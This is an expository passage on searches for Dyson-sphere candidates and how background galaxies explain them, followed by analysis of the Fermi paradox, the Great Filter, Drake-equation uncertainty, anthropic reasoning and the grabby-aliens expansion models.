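Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) looked for anything odd about the stars themselves in *Project Hephaistos III*. They determined masses, radii and surface gravities for the seven original candidates and for three more red dwarfs, H, I and J, whose WISE detections were too weak for the original list. They also took spectra of A, D, H, I and J with the Nordic Optical Telescope on La Palma. Four of the five showed no hydrogen glow. Star I had a weak one, about a seventh of what a young star gathering gas should show and similar to that of an ordinary red dwarf they observed for comparison. All ten appear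 to be normal, settled red dwarfs. That makes a disk left over from a star's birth unlikely, but it isn't evidence for a swarm, because a swarm at these temperatures would hardly change the visible spectrum.

### Galaxies behind the stars

In WISE's images, a point of light spreads over about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns and about 12 arcseconds at 22 microns (one arcsecond is roughly the width of a small coin seen from four kilometres away). Anything bright within a few arcseconds of a star therefore adds to the star's apparent brightness. A galaxy that close to a star, faint in visible light but bright at 12 and 22 microns, would produce the pattern that the 2024 search selected. Astronomers know of such galaxies, called hot dust-obscured galaxies (hot DOGs), whose active nuclei are hidden behind thick dust.

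Radio surveys gave the first reason to doubt the candidates. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. Only about half a percent of red dwarfs give off steady radio waves strong enough to detect, so the stars themselves were unlikely to be the sources.

*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) reports observations of the source near G with two networks of linked radio telescopes, which showed three compact parts. The middle part is so bright for its size that a glowing surface would need to be hotter than 100 million degrees to match it. Such brightness is typical of a black hole at the centre of a galaxy. This part lies more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and the observations detected no radio waves from the star. WISE's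 images are consistent with a separate galaxy, since the light at 3.4 and 4.6 microns centres on the star while the light at 12 and 22 microns shifts towards the galaxy.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, looked for similar shifts in the other nine. They calculated where each star was in 2010, when WISE photographed it, and searched deeper images for faint neighbours. For B, the centre of the 12-micron light lies 2.8 arcseconds from the star and 0.5 from the radio source. For C, it lies 3.7 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 from a faint object that is 90 percent likely to be a galaxy, according to a survey catalogue.

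These two cases are strong because of the match with a second object, since the shifts alone are unremarkable. Ren and colleagues made the same measurements on 155 ordinary red dwarfs, and the distributions they fitted imply that the 12-micron centre shifts at least as far in about 40 percent of stars like B and C.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos IV*, traced the excess in D and E to a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star, using mid-infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope that are more than ten times sharper than WISE's. Both stars supply about 80 percent of the light at 5.6 microns, but at 15 microns the star supplies only about 2 percent for D and 10 percent for E. Redshifted emission lines in the spectra put both galaxies billions of light-years away. D's galaxy is probably a hot dust-obscured galaxy, while E's looks more like a dusty galaxy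 that is forming stars quickly. A 180 K swarm around either star would span less than a hundredth of an arcsecond as seen from Earth, so it could not appear as a separate object.

Two questions about E remain open. A bright clump of the galaxy covers the star at 10 and 15 microns, so Webb could measure the star alone only at 5.6 microns, where a 180 K swarm would emit almost nothing. The galaxy accounts for the excess, but a much smaller swarm could still surround the star. WISE also recorded about three times as much light at 22 microns as Webb did. Zackrisson and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suspect that Webb's measurement missed some of the galaxy's outskirts or that the background subtraction was off.

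### Which candidates remain

The table gives the swarm that would best fit each star's excess and what the follow-up has found.

| Star | Distance in light-years | Best-fitting swarm | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 8% at 138 K | Radio source about 1.3 arcseconds away, probably a galaxy |
| B | 690 | 7% at 275 K | Radio source where the 12-micron light centres |
| C | 720 | 14% at 187 K | Probable galaxy where the 12-micron light centres |
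| D | 690 | 16% at 178 K | Galaxy, seen by Webb |
| E | 900 | 8% at 180 K | Galaxy, seen by Webb |
| F | 860 | 17% at 176 K | No neighbour close enough to explain it |
| G | 810 | 13% at 100 K | Galaxy, seen in radio images |
| H | 880 | 10% at 130 K | Faint probable galaxy nearby, but not at the right spot |
| I | 550 | 15% at 99 K | No neighbour found |
| J | 940 | 6% at 114 K | Two faint neighbours, neither at the right spot |

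F is the only one of the original seven for which nobody has found a plausible source of contamination. H, I and J are also unexplained, but WISE barely detected their excess. The lack of a known neighbour does little to rule out contamination. D had the smallest shift of the nine stars that Ren and colleagues examined, and they rated the evidence of contamination as weak, yet Webb found a galaxy there.

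Sharp mid-infrared images would settle most of these cases. Korn and colleagues calculate that Webb could detect the infrared excess of all ten stars with hour-long exposures, but the current observing programme includes only A, D and E. If an image showed a single unresolved point exactly at the star's position, astronomers would also need a spectrum. Redshifted emission lines would indicate a galaxy almost directly behind the star, silicate features would indicate a disk, and if the spectrum were smooth, a swarm would still be possible. Korn and colleagues now regard background galaxies as the leading explanation for all ten.

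### How many chance alignments to expect

In 2024, Suazo's team considered background galaxies and concluded that they could explain only a minority of the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues, some of whom worked on that search, later re-examined the estimate. About 190,000 galaxies over the whole sky have roughly the right infrared brightness and colour. The chance that one lies within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star is about 12 in a million, so five million stars should produce about 60 such alignments, including about 6 within one arcsecond.

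The 2024 estimate multiplied the same chance of alignment by 200,000, the number of stars that WISE detected at both 12 and 22 microns, which gives only two or three alignments with background galaxies. But a faint red dwarf may be among those 200,000 only because a galaxy behind it made it look brighter, so the sample favors stars that are aligned with galaxies.

The estimate of sixty is too high, since many of those galaxies would also show up at shorter wavelengths and fail the other filters. Hot DOGs would pass them, but the catalogued ones are rare, at about 0.03 per square degree, and would produce only about 0.4 alignments within 3.25 arcseconds. However, the catalogues leave out galaxies as faint as most of these candidates require. Zackrisson and colleagues think it reasonable that hot DOGs are ten times more common at about the brightness needed, which would raise the expected number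 to about four. That is close enough to seven for chance alignments to explain the candidates, but it depends on a guess, because nobody has counted these fainter galaxies. Only about a tenth of such alignments should fall within 1 arcsecond, so candidates D and E are a little surprising, but two cases are too few to support a strong conclusion.

Background galaxies also probably explain why all the candidates are red dwarfs. If the excess around D or E comes from the star's distance, it amounts to at most about 0.3 percent of the Sun's output. Behind a red dwarf, the galaxy looked like a swarm covering a tenth of the star, but behind a star as luminous as the Sun, the same galaxy would have looked like a swarm covering 0.3 percent, which is less than the smallest swarms that Suazo and colleagues modelled.

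A large shift in a WISE image, matched to another object, can show that the extra light comes from somewhere else, but a small shift doesn't prove that it comes from the star. Zackrisson and colleagues suggest checking the shifts early in future searches, which would remove cases like B and C but not D. Sharper surveys of large parts of the sky would help more, because halving the blur cuts the number of chance alignments to a quarter. The telescopes that might make them are still proposals for the 2030s.

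### How many spheres the Galaxy could still hold

None of this weakens the 2022 limits. A background galaxy adds infrared light, so it can make a bare star look as if it has a partial sphere, but it can hardly hide a real one. Suazo and colleagues had also counted the lookalikes as spheres. For nearly complete spheres at about 300 K, the limit is still 1 in 50,000 for nearby stars and about 40 times weaker for the sample that reaches out to 16,000 light-years.

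The limits for partial spheres are weaker still, and Zackrisson and colleagues call them relatively weak except at very high coverage. At 1 percent coverage, a partial sphere is about as bright as a strong debris disk, so WISE data alone cannot set a limit much below the share of stars that have such disks.

The 2024 search's filters probably rejected some real swarms, so its results do not establish that at most a handful of stars in five million have swarms covering a tenth of their light. Faint stars with swarms could have fallen below WISE's detection threshold, and a filter against varying brightness could have removed stars that flicker because of gaps in a swarm.

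These searches rule out an expanding civilization that enclosed most of the stars around the Sun in warm swarms, though observers like us might not have arisen in such a region. They are much less informative about civilizations that stay in their home systems. If the nearby limit held throughout the Galaxy, which has more than 100 billion stars, about two million nearly complete Dyson spheres could still exist, each built by a civilization that enclosed only its own star.

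## How much silence counts: rare origins against rare expansion

Surveys that find no megastructures could mean that capable civilizations almost never arise or that they almost never expand. Only rare expansion would count against the convergence thesis. How strongly the silence supports rare expansion depends on how confident we were, before the surveys, that such civilizations exist.

### The Great Filter

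In *The Great Filter*, the economist Hanson (1998) listed nine steps between dead matter and a civilization that spreads across the visible universe: a suitable star system, something that reproduces (such as RNA), simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and a "colonization explosion". Biologists have a plausible account of each step so far, and technological optimists have one for the last. If all these accounts were right, expanding civilizations should be common. Hanson saw no sign of one among the billion trillion stars of our past universe, so he concluded that at least one step is far harder than it looks, and he called the whole obstacle the Great Filter.

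Getting from lifeless matter to visible expansion must be extremely unlikely. Hanson counted about eleven steps along the way, nine of them biological, and estimated that they could explain the silence if the chance of passing each one averaged 1 percent. The silence constrains only the combined odds, so each step behind us that proves easy makes the steps ahead look harder. Hanson therefore thought evidence of aliens would probably be bad news for humanity.

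The time each step took on Earth doesn't show how hard it was. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick, by trial and error, five locks that take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare attempts that succeed, the last two locks take about 0.24 hours each on average, even though one is ten times harder than the other, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time. Our own history may be a similarly rare success. A step that took 300 million years here might normally take 30 billion years, or a thousand times that.

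Hanson suspects that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. He objects that explanations based on alien behaviour commit what Wright and colleagues later called the monocultural fallacy. If one capable civilization had arisen in each of the 100,000 galaxies that Wright and colleagues tested, and 99 percent of them had destroyed themselves or stayed at home, about 1,000 rebuilt galaxies would remain. These would include any taken over by a machine that had wiped out its makers, since, as *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* points out, an expanding machine is visible too.

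Hanson counts a billion trillion stars, about 100,000 times as many as those galaxies contain. For the remaining stars, he relies mainly on the argument that a fast expander would already have reached us. That argument needs correcting, because we could not have evolved on a planet that someone else had taken.

### How little we know about life's origin

Hanson treated the silence as a surprise that somebody's theory must explain. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, questioned whether we should be surprised at all. They started with the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961 to estimate *N*, the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy, by multiplying seven factors:

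*N* = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The last column of the table gives the range that Sandberg and colleagues considered reasonable for each factor.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R\* | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of those planets where life arises | Hundreds of orders of magnitude |
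| f_i | Share of those where intelligence follows | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Most people who use the Drake equation put in a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how misleading this can be. Suppose the chance of a civilization at any one star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

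They then repeated this with real estimates, drawing each Drake factor at random from published guesses. The average was 53 million civilizations in the Galaxy, but there was a 30 percent chance that the expected number was below one, which they treat as being alone. The chance of being alone in the observable universe was 10 percent. When they used their own ranges, the chance of being alone rose to 52 percent for the Galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe.

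Most of the 38 percent comes from the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues model it as a chemical event that happens at some rate, in some volume of suitable material, over some period. They think the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude for the period and at least 20 for the volume, since the right ingredients may have come together only in thin films at a few warm sites. The rate is far more uncertain. If life began when a long molecule assembled by chance, each extra link multiplied the odds against it, so a modest uncertainty about the molecule's length becomes a huge uncertainty about the rate. They use a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

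About a third of such a curve lies more than 22 orders of magnitude below its centre, where we would not expect life to arise even once among the 10²² or so stars in the observable universe. With a standard deviation of 10 orders of magnitude, that share would be between 1 and 2 percent. The centre matters much less. Sandberg and colleagues found that raising it by a factor of ten billion made little difference. Anyone who thinks that chemistry offers a gradual path to the first living things should use a narrower curve, and would then find an empty universe much more surprising.

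They also calculated how the silence should change these probabilities, depending on which part of it we count.

| What nobody has found | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 52% | 38% |
| A civilization among 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| A civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| A Type III civilization in the G-HAT survey | 66% | 54% |
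| Any sign that settlers have reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The G-HAT row assumes an even chance that Type III civilizations are possible at all. If they are impossible, the survey would find nothing however many civilizations there were, so finding nothing can favour our being alone by at most two to one. That would raise 52 percent to at most 68, and the actual result is 66. The formula behind the settlement row assumes that every detectable civilization goes on to settle the Galaxy, so it can't show that expansion is rare, and rare origins have to explain almost all of the silence.

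The silence most lowers our estimate of whichever factor we knew least about. After the G-HAT update, the median estimate for the share of planets with life drops from 0.64 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, while the median lifetime of a civilization only drops from 1 million years to 900,000. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is very weak evidence that we will soon die out or that interstellar travel is impossible. They say this would change if our uncertainty about the steps before civilization fell below seven orders of magnitude, or if the share of civilizations that become detectable were radically uncertain. They gave that share a range of only two orders of magnitude, which is narrow for a quantity that depends on the abilities and goals of beings we have never met.

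### Silence limits only a product

The trade-off between origins and expansion fits in one formula. Suppose that the surveyed volume should contain λ capable civilizations that arose early enough for us to see their works. Let *c* be the fraction that expand and *s* the chance that the survey detects one that has expanded. If civilizations arise and expand independently, the chance of detecting none is

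P(silence) = exp(−λ*cs*)

The three quantities appear only as a product. Halving *c* and doubling λ leaves the probability of silence unchanged, so we can't use a survey of this kind to determine which of the three is small.

This example uses invented numbers. It assumes that the survey detects every expander (*s* = 1) and compares a universe where every capable civilization expands (*c* = 1) with one where a tenth do (*c* = 0.1). The rows of the table differ only in what we knew about λ before looking. In the last two rows, every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely.

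| What we knew about λ | Chance of silence if all expand | Chance of silence if a tenth expand | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 0.7% | 61% | 90 |
| Between 0.001 and 1,000 | 46% | 62% | 1.4 |
| Between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁸ | 71% | 74% | 1.05 |

Someone who began with even odds between the two universes would give the one where all expand a probability of about 1 percent in the first row, 42 percent in the second and 49 percent in the third, even though the evidence is the same. When λ is uncertain, silence roughly rules out values above 1/*c*, so lowering *c* from 1 to 0.1 leaves one more order of magnitude of λ possible. That matters if only about three were possible before, but hardly at all if about 20 were. In the last row, silence would be just 1.3 times as likely in a universe where only one civilization in a million expands as in one where they all do.

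The ratio of 90 is sensitive to other assumptions too. If λ is known to be 5 but the survey has only a 1 percent chance of noticing an expander, the ratio falls to 1.05. The ratio also assumes that civilizations are independent of one another. If there is a 20 percent chance that star travel is impossible for everyone, which would make silence certain whatever civilizations want, the ratio falls from 90 to about 3.3. Sandberg and colleagues make a similar adjustment for the possibility that some common reason would keep us from recognizing any civilization at all.

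In 2021, Olson and Ord published a version of this formula for civilizations that spread between galaxies. They multiplied the rate at which civilizations like ours appear by the fraction *q* that expand, and assumed that every order of magnitude of that rate within a wide range was equally likely. A survey that found nothing then left their estimate of *q* unchanged. This exact result also relies on the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours theories with more observers in our situation and had already lowered their estimate of *q* before the survey.

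So silence is weak evidence against expansion if we know almost nothing about origins, but strong evidence that origins are rare if we are confident in expansion. The G-HAT limit of about 3 galaxies in 100,000 means less than one expander per 3 × 10¹⁵ stars, assuming 10¹¹ stars per galaxy. This limit covers only expanders that capture more than 85 percent of a galaxy's starlight. The next table shows how many capable civilizations this would allow, depending on the share that expand that far.

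| Share that expand | Most capable civilizations allowed |
|---|---|
| All | One in 33,000 galaxies |
| 1 in 10 | One in 3,300 galaxies |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in 33 galaxies |
| 1 in a million | 30 in every galaxy |

Someone who thinks nearly every capable agent expands can keep that view by accepting the first row. But they can't also believe that our Galaxy has a typical share of dozens of old civilizations, unless expanders can't fill a galaxy or they use much less of its light.

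### Arguments over the starting odds

The silence is weak evidence against expansion because the wide ranges allow very low values of λ. Whether we should take those values seriously depends partly on whether our own existence is evidence that life arises easily.

Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that life's appearance on Earth is not evidence that life arises easily, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had arisen. Daniel Whitmire disagrees in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), comparing the problem to your own conception, which could have happened whether or not your parents used contraception. Your existence is still evidence that they didn't, and if the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, he puts the probability that they didn't at 99 percent.

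Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, used Whitmire's reasoning against Sandberg and colleagues. If we expect *n* technological civilizations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*n*), which is below 5 percent when *n* is below 0.051. Since at least one exists, they discarded all lower values. Their re-run of the original calculation gave a 26 percent probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Discarding the low values cut this to 2.4 percent, and cut the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy from 48 to 32 percent. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their premise is disputed.

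Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, side with Carter and don't count our existence as evidence, since all observers would find that they had evolved. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also describe their result as confirming Carter's argument, yet their formula has the same form as Baak and Snoek's. Under it, our existence counts against origin rates so low that observers would probably arise nowhere, but hardly distinguishes between higher rates. Brewer and colleagues reject another approach, in which our existence alone would make us 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

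The two groups differ most over which planets to count. Brewer and colleagues count all the suitable planets in the universe, while Baak and Snoek count only those in the part we can observe. If the universe is much larger than the observable part, observers were likely to arise somewhere even at rates far below Baak and Snoek's limit, and we would be those observers.

Their limit also matters less to the weight of the silence than it seems to. It applies to about 2 × 10²² stars, while G-HAT covered about 10¹⁶. Scaled down to G-HAT's stars, it would mean that λ for the surveyed galaxies is at least about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the widest range in the example starts there instead, silence is 1.14 times as likely when a tenth expand as when all do, compared with 1.05 before.

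Another argument for easy origins is that life appeared on Earth early, perhaps within the first 500 million years. From this, Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded in 2002, with 95 percent confidence, that life arises on more than 13 percent of Earth-like planets. Brewer's *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) traces this result to an overconfident starting assumption, which spread belief evenly over the probability itself instead of over its order of magnitude. In the formulas that Brewer and colleagues compare in 2026, an early start is only three to seven times more likely at the most favourable rate, about two origins per billion years, than at a vanishingly small one, so it barely shifts belief across a range of 200 orders of magnitude. The exact factor depends on whether the window for life to arise ends today or at the end of the Sun's main lifetime.

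Some writers start with more pessimistic priors than Sandberg and colleagues. The physicist Max Tegmark treats every order of magnitude as equally likely for the distance to our nearest neighbours. Only six orders of magnitude separate the radius of our Galaxy from that of the observable universe, and the distance has no upper limit, so once we know the Galaxy is otherwise empty, our nearest neighbours are probably beyond the observable universe. Lacki's *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) goes further by treating even the number of orders of magnitude as uncertain, and gets a 15 percent probability that life has arisen on any other planet in the universe. Both priors express ignorance and draw on no chemistry. Verendel and Häggström warn that this field has neither solid independent support for a prior nor enough data to outweigh its effects, so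 every conclusion is "highly tentative".

### Discoveries that would shift the blame

Evidence that life starts easily could make the silence count for much more. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped Mars would prove sterile: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit." If life had started independently on two planets around the same star, the origin of life could hardly be the main filter. Hanson adds that Martian life would have to differ enough from ours to show a separate start, because rocks can carry microbes between planets.

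Finding that life began separately on Mars would remove most of the uncertainty in Sandberg and colleagues' calculation. In their table, the factors before civilization other than life's origin span about seven orders of magnitude in total, roughly the range at which they say their conclusion could change. But their factor for life's origin counts only life that can evolve further, so it includes the difficult transition from RNA to a system that builds proteins. Finding simple Martian replicators that never made that transition would leave much of the uncertainty in place.

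Verendel and Häggström tested Hanson and Bostrom's reasoning with three unknowns: the chance that a planet develops primitive life, the chance that primitive life leads to a civilization like ours, and the chance that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe. When they treated the three as independent, finding primitive life elsewhere always lowered the expected chance of becoming visible, as Hanson and Bostrom predicted. When they instead made all three chances equal, on the assumption that universes tend to be either friendly or hostile to complexity at every level, finding life raised the expected chance of becoming visible.

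They consider the case where all three chances are equal too extreme to be a very good choice, and it isn't much comfort anyway. If there are 10²² suitable planets and none has produced a visible civilization, the three chances multiplied together can't be much more than 10⁻²², so each is at most about one in 20 million. Finding life would raise the estimate towards that limit but not past it.

*Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) considers a proposed space telescope that could search about 60 rocky planets around other stars for life. If it found none, we could say with 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of such planets have life. That would hardly change the range of estimates for how often life begins, which spans hundreds of orders of magnitude, but a single confirmed detection would rule out nearly all of its low end.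 If all 60 planets had life and a second search found no technology on any of them, at most 5 percent of planets with life would have detectable technology. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think this would suggest a filter close to our own stage, either just behind us or just ahead.

Ruins would be more direct evidence than microbes because they would show that every step leading to technology can happen twice. If they led us to conclude that each galaxy had produced even one capable civilization, λ for the G-HAT survey would be about 100,000, and at most 3 in 100,000 of those civilizations could have filled their galaxies. But *c* would then be small at least partly because civilizations die, so a small *c* would be weak evidence about what they sought.

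Finding living alien civilizations would be worse for the thesis that advanced agents expand. Haqq-Misra and colleagues write that finding many planets with lasting, planet-wide technology would be cause for celebration, since it would mean that civilizations can survive the stage we are in. But if those civilizations were also millions of years old and able to travel between stars, they would have had the time and means to expand and not done so.

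## Why observers find themselves in places no one has taken

If an expanding civilization had reached the Sun two billion years ago and taken the planets apart, nobody would have evolved here to notice. A species that evolves on its own planet will find its neighbourhood free of aliens, whether expanders occupy a millionth of the universe or nearly all of it. Hart's observation that nobody has colonized the Earth is therefore very weak evidence about how common expanders are.

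This selection effect works only if no species like ours can arise in the places that expanders take. If they left living planets alone (the "zoo hypothesis"), we might be inside their territory, and an empty neighbourhood would be informative again. The effect also doesn't apply to civilizations that enclose their own star and stop there. A Dyson sphere 1,000 light-years away would not have kept us from evolving, so searches of nearby stars are still a fair test for such civilizations.

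### How few expanders would fill the universe

The calculations in the previous section treated each galaxy as a separate test, which is a mistake if expanders can cross from one galaxy to the next. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extended Hart and Tipler's argument to the whole universe with a model that has only three inputs: how often a galaxy produces an expander, how fast expanders travel, and the earliest date at which one could appear. He assumes that an occupied galaxy stays occupied and produces no more observers like us. The occupied share of the universe is then

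*f* = 1 − e^(−*X*)

where *X* is the average number of expanders that would have reached a given galaxy by now.

Kipping uses 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang as the earliest date, because the Earth took about that long to produce us. His more cautious date is 7.3 billion years, which adds the 2.8 billion years that passed before the oldest well-dated small planets formed.

| Speed | Earliest expanders | Origins needed to fill half the universe |
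|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | One in 240,000 galaxies, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶ stars |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | One in a million galaxies, or 10¹⁷ stars |
| Almost light speed | 4.5 billion years | One in a billion galaxies, or 10²⁰ stars |

Centauri Dreams noted that, in the last row, only one in 100 quintillion stars needs to produce an expander. The number of origins needed falls so steeply because an expander's territory grows with the cube of its speed.

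Half the universe is full when *X* is 0.69, and 99.9 percent is full when *X* is 6.9, so a tenfold increase in origins takes the universe from half full to almost completely full. Our uncertainty about how often life begins covers many orders of magnitude, so we might expect the universe to be either almost untouched or almost full. Even in an almost full universe, young species would still find themselves in the gaps.

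### Seeing expanders before they arrive

Distant galaxies are a better test because their light can reach us before their occupants do. The typical galaxy in Huang and colleagues' sample is about 280 million light-years away. Ships leaving it at a tenth of light speed would arrive 2.5 billion years after the light from their departure, and any species that evolved here during that time could watch them coming. The gap would be 31 million years at 90 percent of light speed and less than 3 million at 99 percent.

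Ships that travel at a fraction *v* of light speed could have reached us only from a sphere with *v*³ times the volume of the one from which light could have reached us. Olson and Ord use this to calculate how many expanders should be visible from a place that none has reached. The second and third columns of the table apply their formulas to a universe in which expanders have taken half of space. The last column gives the largest share of space they could have taken, at 95 percent confidence, if we see none.

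| Speed, share of light speed | Expanders in view if half is taken | Chance of seeing none | Largest share taken if we see none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 690 | practically zero | 0.3% |
| 30% | 25 | practically zero | 8% |
| 50% | 4.9 | 0.8% | 35% |
| 80% | 0.66 | 52% | 96% |
| 90% | 0.26 | 77% | 99.97% |

So fast expansion can explain the silence even if expanders hold most of the universe, but the speed has to be very high. If expanders held half the universe and traveled at half of light speed, like Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket, we would have less than a 1 percent chance of seeing an empty sky. At 80 percent of light speed, like their fusion rocket, the odds would be about even.

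The table assumes that astronomers would have noticed every expander whose light has arrived. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, worked out how the regions expanders occupy would look. He assumed that expanders arise in proportion to the number of Earth-like planets of about the Earth's age that have escaped recent gamma-ray bursts. He inferred how often they arise from how late humanity might be compared with other species at our stage. In every scenario that produced a visible region, the nearest one was usually about a billion light-years away and typically covered about 1 percent of the sky, the area of about 2,000 full Moons, give or take a factor of ten.

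If expansion proceeds at a tenth of light speed, occupied regions would cover 11 percent of the sky if humanity arrived at the average time, and 98 percent if we were very late. At 90 percent of light speed, the figures fall to 0.016 and 0.5 percent. Olson expects better technology to make galaxies look more artificial and ships travel faster, so we would be least likely to see the most dramatic transformations.

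Even regions this large could be overlooked, because galaxies a billion light-years away are faint and have to be measured before anyone can tell that they look unusual. The infrared surveys examined mostly nearer galaxies, and Lacki's deeper search could detect only very cold, completely enclosed ones. Olson recommends narrow, deep surveys in many directions, which would need to detect only a few altered galaxies inside each region.

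### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, added a second piece of evidence, the date we appeared. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed in every direction, visibly changes the space it takes, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. They estimate their model's three unknowns from what we know about the Earth and the sky.

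The first is a power, *n*, the number of "hard steps" that Carter proposed evolution had to get through to produce a species like ours. Each step would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes all *n* steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. If *n* is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of completing them.

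Planets that complete all the hard steps tend to complete them at roughly even intervals, as in Hanson's example of the locks. Earth had life about 0.4 billion years after it became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, out of a habitable period of about 5.4 billion years. The first interval suggests about 12 hard steps and the second about 4. Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 as a cautious middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

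The second unknown is how often grabby civilizations arise. Hanson and colleagues assume that today is a typical time for one to begin, and work out the rate that would make this true. They argue that our date can be used this way even if our descendants never expand, just as you could estimate a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping.

They estimate the third unknown, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we don't see any grabby civilizations. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit this observation badly. When they simulated a power of 6 and expansion at half of light speed, at least three quarters of new grabby civilizations could already see another one. They conclude that the real speed is above half of light speed, assuming we would have noticed a grabby civilization if one were visible.

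The argument that grabby aliens exist depends mostly on how early we appeared. About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long. If planets around those stars can produce civilizations, the *T*ⁿ rule implies that most civilizations will appear in the distant future. When Hanson and colleagues let planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we were among the earliest 1 percent of civilizations for nearly every setting they tried. With a limit of 10 billion years and six hard steps, we would still be among the earliest 11 percent.

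Grabby aliens would explain why we appeared so soon. If they are going to fill the universe, there will be no free planets left for later species to evolve on, so civilizations like ours have to appear early or not at all. From their three estimates, Hanson and colleagues calculate that:

- grabby civilizations arise about once per million galaxies and already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe;
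- each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies;
- if our descendants expand, they will meet another one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model does not depend on what share of civilizations become grabby. If only one in a million does, the other 999,999 are quiet and have no effect on the calculation. But the share does affect what we should expect to find nearby. At the middle estimate, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for each grabby one before we should expect even one other civilization ever to have arisen in our Galaxy. For us to expect one that is active now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million to one, assuming each quiet civilization lasts a million years. If nearly every civilization expands, we should expect to find no others in our Galaxy, past or present.

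### Two ways to count observers

Whether our early arrival needs explaining depends on how we reason from the fact that we exist. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you treat yourself as a random pick from all actual observers of some kind. The Self-Indication Assumption also makes a theory more probable in proportion to how many observers it puts in your situation.

Suppose we consider two possible universes equally likely. In the first, nobody expands, and 10 civilizations appear around our date and 990 later. In the second, expanders have taken half of space and will soon take the rest, so 5 civilizations appear around our date and 5 later. A random civilization has a 1 percent chance of being as early as we are in the first universe and a 50 percent chance in the second, so self-sampling favours the universe with expanders by 50 to 1. Self-indication compares only the number of civilizations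 around our date, 10 against 5, so it favours the universe without expanders by 2 to 1.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Hanson and colleagues implicitly use self-sampling. Under self-indication, civilizations in the far future don't count against a theory, so our early date isn't surprising and the main argument that grabby aliens exist no longer applies.

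Self-indication also counts against the claim that nearly all capable civilizations expand. Olson and Ord found that it divides the probability of each value of *q*, the share of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand, by *q*. Someone who started with even odds between "all expand" and "one in a thousand expands" would then favour the second by 1,000 to 1. When few civilizations expand, many more can arise before the universe fills up, so there are more observers like us. The result holds only if we are extremely uncertain about how often civilizations arise and very high rates are possible.

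This doesn't refute the convergence thesis, because *q* combines survival, the desire to expand and the ability to do so. Olson and Ord show that self-indication lowers our estimate of each independent factor in the same way, with the largest effect on the factor we were least sure about. Someone confident that capable agents want resources would mostly become more pessimistic about survival or spaceflight.

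Grace (2010) had reached a similar conclusion about the Great Filter in *SIA doomsday*. Suppose that only one planet in a million ever produces an expander. If the filter comes early, only one of those million planets produces a civilization at our stage. If it comes late, all million could, but only one would get past the filter. Self-indication then favours the late filter by up to a million to one. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* explains that Sandberg and colleagues could treat the silence as weak evidence about late filters because life might almost never begin, but that self-indication gives overwhelming reason to reject that possibility.

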